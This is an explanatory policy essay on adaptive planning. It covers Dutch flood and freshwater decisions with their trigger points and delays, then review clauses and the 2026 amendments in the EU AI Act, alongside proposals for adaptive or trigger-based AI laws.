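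Much of the advice concerns timing. The existing storm surge barriers reach the end of their lives in the second half of this century, according to the 2027 programme (Deltaprogramma, 2026). Verdaas nevertheless wants preparations to start now for replacing the Maeslantkering, the barrier that protects the Rotterdam area. The reasoning is the same as in the dike example. Deltaprogramma (2026) describes separate agendas for preparing decisions that the government cannot or need not make yet and for the research those decisions require. The regional water authority HHNK explains in *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions* that the reviewers sorted existing choices by whether they remained sound, could be improved, needed adjusting or required the government to prepare an alternative.

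The IJsselmeer advice closely resembles the 2013 illustration. Verdaas recommends changing the lake's level in steps so that it can supply more water. The necessary work includes adapting marinas so that boats can reach the jetties at low water, which suggests that the lake would be drawn down further in dry periods. That option remains available if the government chooses pumps.

New evidence can show that a tipping point is closer, but the figure of 2% of GDP also reflects a judgement about how much damage the country should be willing to accept. The timing may have helped the argument, because the Rhine had just fallen to its lowest level in 80 years and the government had formally declared a water shortage. In November the minister warned parliament that low river and groundwater levels could last up to a year or more, according to 1848.nl's *Verzamelbrief Water* (2026). One dry summer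 provides little evidence of a long-term trend, but Haasnoot and colleagues had predicted that a dry year would make the public more willing to support large measures.

Most of this is still advice. The government settles its strategic choices in a National Water Programme, and the next one covers 2028 to 2033. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (2026) planned to send a draft to parliament early in 2027, allow six months for comments and adopt the final version at the end of that year. Unlike an EPA Administrator, who ends a review with a binding rule, the Dutch commissioner gives proposals to a minister, who must then find the money for them.

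The commissioner had already said in the 2025 Delta Programme that the Delta Fund was too small, mainly because more dikes needed strengthening than previously thought. On 16 October 2026, five weeks after receiving the review, Karremans sent parliament a letter on priorities for the fund. Kostić, a member of parliament, asked about the letter, and Karremans (2026) replied in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kostić over de prioritering*. By Kostić's account, the letter removes money from 2033 for a programme to improve the country's large waters and moves €567 million to repairing and maintaining concrete infrastructure. This shows ministers moving money between existing needs soon after the commissioner had asked for much more, though it does not settle whether they will double water spending.

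### Late signals and late measures

A plan that relies on triggers works only if someone notices them in time. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that this is hard for extreme events, because river peaks vary greatly from year to year and measurements cover a short period. Suppose a certain flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year and climate change doubles that to 2%. The chance of no such flood in 50 years would be 61% at the original risk and 36% at the higher one, so 50 years without one would be weak evidence about whether the risk had doubled.

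They consider gradual developments such as sea-level rise, population and land use easier to detect. This helps only partly with the dike, because its trigger depends on the rate of sea-level rise. Over ten years, rises of 10 and 15 mm a year differ by only 5 cm. If weather shifts the average sea level by a few centimetres from one year to the next, planners may need most of that decade to tell the two rates apart, and at the faster rate the decision is due in year 13. Judge and Petersen also list timely detection among the practical problems of adaptive rules. The Signal Group partly addresses this problem, because its members can recommend acting on a possible acceleration before measurements confirm it.

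Vague objectives are a related problem, because planners cannot say when a measure will stop meeting its objective unless the objective is specific. Haasnoot and colleagues observe that policymakers sometimes prefer to keep targets vague. In September 2026 the Netherlands Court of Audit recommended that the minister make the objectives on freshwater shortages more specific. The 2027 programme now proposes to set targets for water availability.

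The Court's main finding was that the government had been slow to carry out measures it had already chosen. Its auditors examined the first phase of the freshwater programme, from 2015 to 2021, and found that nearly three quarters of the measures they studied were late. The 15 measures for the main rivers and lakes were an average of three years late. Spending reached €513 million, about 40% over the budget of €365 million. The minister had regarded these measures as easy to achieve, and many were already planned before the programme included them. The second phase, which runs until the end of 2026, has also fallen behind.

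Two of the delays are directly relevant to adaptive planning. A new decree on water levels in the IJsselmeer took effect five years late. Haasnoot and colleagues proposed flexible levels in this lake as a first measure. A project to measure the flow along part of the Rhine continuously was four years late, so the information planners rely on can be delayed as well as the measures.

The auditors studied freshwater projects, so their figures do not measure how promptly the government strengthens dikes. Deltaprogramma also reports that authorities used newer freshwater measures successfully in the summer of 2026 and that the drought would have caused considerably greater problems without them. This is the programme's assessment of its own work. The Court found that measures often stayed on schedule when the minister shared the cost and regional authorities joined the planning early enough. It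 therefore recommended continuous national funding for the regions.

Planners can also allow for delays when they set a trigger. Suppose the replacement dike is likely to take 23 years instead of 20. If the sea rises by 10 mm a year, planners need to decide when the observed rise reaches 27 cm. If it rises by 15 mm a year, they need to decide at 15.5 cm, after about ten years, when they may only just have established which of the two rates they face.

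## Laws on artificial intelligence: review clauses and the case for adaptive rules

Lawmakers who regulate artificial intelligence may not know what to monitor, whereas Dutch planners know to watch the sea level even though they cannot tell how fast it will rise. The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act sorted AI systems by purpose, such as health care, education or policing, and placed stricter duties on the riskier ones. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The same model could help diagnose a patient, write a story or produce software, so its purpose did not indicate how risky it was.

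Lawmakers were still negotiating and could change the design. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law, Parliament and the Council of member states added a chapter that regulates general-purpose models by capability. The law entered into force in August 2024.

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, argues that the Act's timing was lucky. He believes that if it had passed before ChatGPT appeared, the old design would have become hard to change. He writes in *Adaptive Regulation* (2026) that broad wording can cover new variations on a familiar technology but cannot fix a law whose basic categories no longer make sense.

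### How the AI Act can change

The Act bans some practices and lists others as high-risk. The high-risk list covers eight areas, including employment, education and border control, and names specific uses within each. Companies that sell systems for those uses will have to meet requirements meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A separate high-risk category covers AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

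The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out the scheduled reviews. How a change can follow depends on the part of the Act.

| Part of the Act | Scheduled review | Route to a change |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses within the eight areas | Every year | Delegated act |
| Banned practices | Every year | New legislation |
| The eight areas themselves | By August 2028, then every four years | New legislation |
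| The Act as a whole, including its definition of an AI system | By August 2029, then every four years | New legislation for the definition |

A delegated act lets the Commission change non-essential parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. To add a use to the high-risk list, the Commission must show that the use poses at least as much risk as those already listed. To remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not reduce overall protection. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. The yearly reviews continue as long as the Commission holds this power, initially until August 2029.

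Schrepel compared these arrangements with those in seven other EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, which cover subjects from online platforms to computer chips. He used 14 criteria in four groups: how regulators monitor a law's effects, what prompts a revision, what they can revise and how, and who is responsible for learning from experience.

Most of the laws require some monitoring, and nearly all schedule reviews, typically every three to five years. Only the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, comes close to giving regulators real-time data. Most give outside groups a modest role in revisions, but under all eight laws only the Commission can formally start one. The AI Act scores unusually well on consultation and learning, partly because its AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, can recommend changes to the high-risk list and the bans.

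Schrepel also credits the AI Act with clear indicators for assessing its performance. Under Article 112, the Commission must look at fines, regulators' resources and the number of companies entering the market. But the article sets no value for any of these that would trigger a review, as the Dutch planners' water levels do. His study measures what lawmakers wrote, so a law can score well even if its reviews are late or change nothing.

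### The first yearly review

The first review was due in August 2025, but the Commission missed the deadline (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). It published its findings on 20 May 2026. The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) recommends no immediate change to the high-risk list. It identifies one potential gap in the bans, concerning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

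The Commission's evidence included a consultation of member states in May and June 2025, in which most saw no need for changes. They thought it was too early to judge, since the bans had applied only since February and the high-risk duties had not started. A public consultation that summer drew 547 responses. Around 20% of respondents proposed additions to the high-risk list, and slightly more than 10% proposed new bans. The Commission counted respondents who skipped these questions as satisfied with the lists, which overstates support for them.

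For evidence of harm, officials examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, taken from a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The database uses AI to collect reports, mostly from the media. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. Officials looked more closely at about 30%, but many entries were too brief to classify, so the Commission gave only rough proportions. The newest incident was almost a year old when the report appeared.

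The Commission listed several concerns for further monitoring. One member state asked whether therapy chatbots that do not count as medical devices should be classed as high-risk. The Commission found that most would not fit any listed high-risk use, but wanted to see how existing rules worked before adding a new one. It took a similar view of AI companions and systems used in debt collection.

This review only partly meets the first condition of planned adaptation, because it covers two lists and leaves the rest of the Act for later. It also falls short on the second, because officials gathered opinions and existing reports, whereas Congress had paid for ten years of new research on airborne particles. For the next review, due in 2026, the Commission plans more systematic monitoring with national authorities and expects to learn from regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems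 under supervision.

### The 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them. Duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

The European Commission proposed the delay in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on 19 November 2025, six months before it published the yearly review, so the review did not prompt the delay. The European Parliament (2026) had also voted on its own amendments in March, before approving the final text in June. Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. They argued that starting on time would have raised costs too much.

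That is evidence about whether Europe was ready for the duties, but nobody could yet know how well they protected people, because they had never applied. By the standard of the 2010 American survey, the postponement was therefore mostly change without learning, although it responded to real problems. Had the duties applied on schedule, companies forced to comply without standards might also have interpreted the law so differently that regulators would have learned little from their experience.

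Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich note in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that commentators saw American political pressure behind the decision to revise the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and says the amendments only postponed the problem.

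The delay also weakens the later reviews. Lawmakers moved the start of the duties but did not change the review dates in Article 112. When the Commission reports on the eight areas in August 2028, it will have eight months of experience with the listed uses instead of two years. The duties for regulated products will start on the day that report is due.

The same law added a ban that is more closely connected to the review. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. In the law's preamble, lawmakers cite the duty to keep the Act's bans under review.

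The review supported this ban but probably did not cause it. In March, two months before the Commission published its finding, Bertuzzi reported that lawmakers and governments were already pushing for the ban. The Commission could not have added it by delegated act, so it helped that Parliament and the Council were already considering a bill. That bill went from proposal to adoption in less than eight months, which suggests that legislation need not be as slow as Schrepel fears. But adding a ban is a much smaller task than rebuilding the Act around a new kind of technology.

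### The case for adaptive rules

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), published by George Washington University, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. The paper starts from four features that such technologies often share. Regulators know little at first and the technology keeps changing, both of which favour periodic review. The technology may also bring unlikely but extreme harms or benefits, for which the paper recommends working through scenarios in advance. Finally, companies or users may evade a rule or campaign against it, so the paper recommends preparing to cope with harms that the rule fails to prevent.

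Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that governments get more than one attempt at regulating AI. They recall that when steam trains were new, officials worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. In their view, waiting for certainty would not have avoided the mistake, because deciding not to regulate also shapes how a technology develops. They want regulators to gather evidence throughout a law's life and to improve how they learn.

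In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, proposes that lawmakers decide on future revisions now by passing statutes that take effect only if a set trigger occurs. If AI causes job losses, for example, extra unemployment benefits could begin automatically, and taxes on the wealthy could rise with inequality. Once models passed a chosen benchmark, companies might have to stop training them on material about human psychological weaknesses. Several AI companies have already promised to add safeguards when their models reach certain capabilities, but Skladany objects that these promises carry no penalties and do not bind every company.

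Skladany's proposal, like all automatic adjustment, has the weakness that drafters must know in advance what to measure. In 2021 the drafters could have written a trigger for a more accurate medical system, but they had no category for general-purpose models and so were unlikely to write a trigger for ChatGPT. Unemployment is easier to measure than a model's capabilities, but someone would still have to establish that AI had caused it. Skladany expects legislators to keep amending the triggers, so review would still be needed.

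Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want fewer rules for now and much more preparation. They argue that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what risks it will bring, and that governments take years to hire experts and set up secure testing. They therefore want governments to build that capacity immediately and regulate if the need becomes clear. They think the stakes are so high that they would spend almost unlimited public money on this, even on measures with a 95% chance of being wasted.

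They also doubt that governments can simply correct a bad early rule, because rules tend to persist. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made largely obsolete. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser agree that institutions favour stability over revision, but conclude that lawmakers should build revision into the rules. The 2026 amendments partly support both views, because lawmakers reopened the AI Act within two years but did so before there was any experience with its main duties.

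### Speed and irreversible harm

Critics of periodic review can point out that AI models change in months while reviews take years. For example, the new ban took effect eighteen months after the last incident found in the Commission's database search, even though a bill was already under negotiation.

Schrepel proposes reviewing technical annexes every year and core provisions every five years, with emergency reviews in between. He would also have companies report in machine-readable formats so that regulators notice problems sooner. Skladany's triggers would remove the wait for a new law, and Winter and Bullock would speed up the response by preparing staff and legal powers beforehand. This preparation follows the same reasoning as the Dutch dike example.

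Faster reviews do not help if the first serious harm is irreversible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If it is dangerous, each period without a safeguard carries a 10% chance of disaster. The safeguard prevents the disaster and costs 50 per period. After one period, a review shows whether the technology is dangerous, and the government keeps the safeguard for the second period only if it is.

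| Policy | Average cost if a disaster costs 2,000 | Average cost if a disaster costs 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard first, then review | 75 | 75 |
| Wait, then review | 125 | 65 |
| Permanent safeguard, no review | 100 | 100 |

The government saves 25 by reviewing the safeguard instead of making it permanent, however large the disaster. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to start with a stricter rule, but that rule can still be open to review. In this example, starting with the stricter rule is cheaper if a disaster would cost more than 1,000. For AI, there is no agreement on how much a disaster would cost or how likely one is.

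Winter and Bullock accept that even a small chance of an effectively infinite loss could justify precaution in theory. They doubt that this argument settles AI policy, because authoritarian states would continue the research and because AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Skladany would instead write bans in advance for the most dangerous uses, such as having AI design biological agents and having robots make them without human involvement.

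The example also assumes that a review can discover the danger before a disaster. Waiting alone would reveal very little, because one period without a disaster would lower the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous only from 50% to about 47%. Regulators would need to test systems and study near misses, as American air accident investigators do. In its first yearly review, the European Commission set aside incidents that involved only hypothetical risks, so its search was poorly suited to identifying rare disasters that had not yet happened.

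Officials elsewhere in the EU's system look further ahead. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, briefed an advisory forum on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Commission could choose to include such information in the yearly review.

### Legal certainty and industry influence

The objection that companies need stable rules applies to AI as well. Schrepel warns against replacing outdated rules with constantly changing ones. But he points out that, for the EU's Court of Justice, legal certainty means people can know "precisely the extent of the obligations imposed on them". In his view, a law can meet that standard if it states in advance when reviews will happen, what will prompt a change and how officials will make it. Skladany makes a similar case for his triggers, arguing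 that AI companies could read the consequences before they acted.

The 2026 amendments complicate that defence. The Commission originally proposed its own trigger, under which the high-risk duties for listed uses would start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Companies would not have known the exact date in advance. Parliament and the Council replaced the trigger with a fixed start date of 2 December 2027, which made planning easier but meant that earlier progress on standards could no longer bring the protections forward.

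The law also protects investments already made, like the carbon storage proposal that did not change existing licences. If a company puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to bring listed systems to market under this exemption, so providing certainty also leaves some people with less protection for longer.

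Industry influence is harder to address, because AI companies hold much of the evidence that a review needs. Of the 409 organisations that answered the Commission's consultation, 150 were companies, 93 were associations, 56 were civil society groups and five were consumer organisations. These figures do not prove that companies steered the result. Most respondents did not call for the removal of any ban or high-risk use, and the Commission proposed no removals.

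The amendments offer a clearer example of companies' experience leading to a looser rule. The original Act required companies to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. Lawmakers now require companies only to take measures to support that understanding, citing stakeholders' experience and data on the burden for smaller firms. The companies' complaint may well have been justified, but a company can document its compliance costs more easily than the public can document the benefits of better-trained staff.

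Regulators can reduce this imbalance by collecting evidence themselves. The amended Act allows the AI Office to demand access to AI systems, appoint independent experts and order companies to keep data. These powers cover systems built on a company's own general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms. The powers are meant for checking compliance, but the evidence could also inform reviews of the Act.

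Another safeguard is to let more parties start a review. The American programmes separated assessment from decision, while the Commission does both in the AI Act's yearly review. Schrepel suggests that member states with at least 35% of the EU's population should be able to demand a review when they see a law failing. For now, the AI Board can recommend changes to the high-risk list and the bans, but the Commission decides whether to pursue them.
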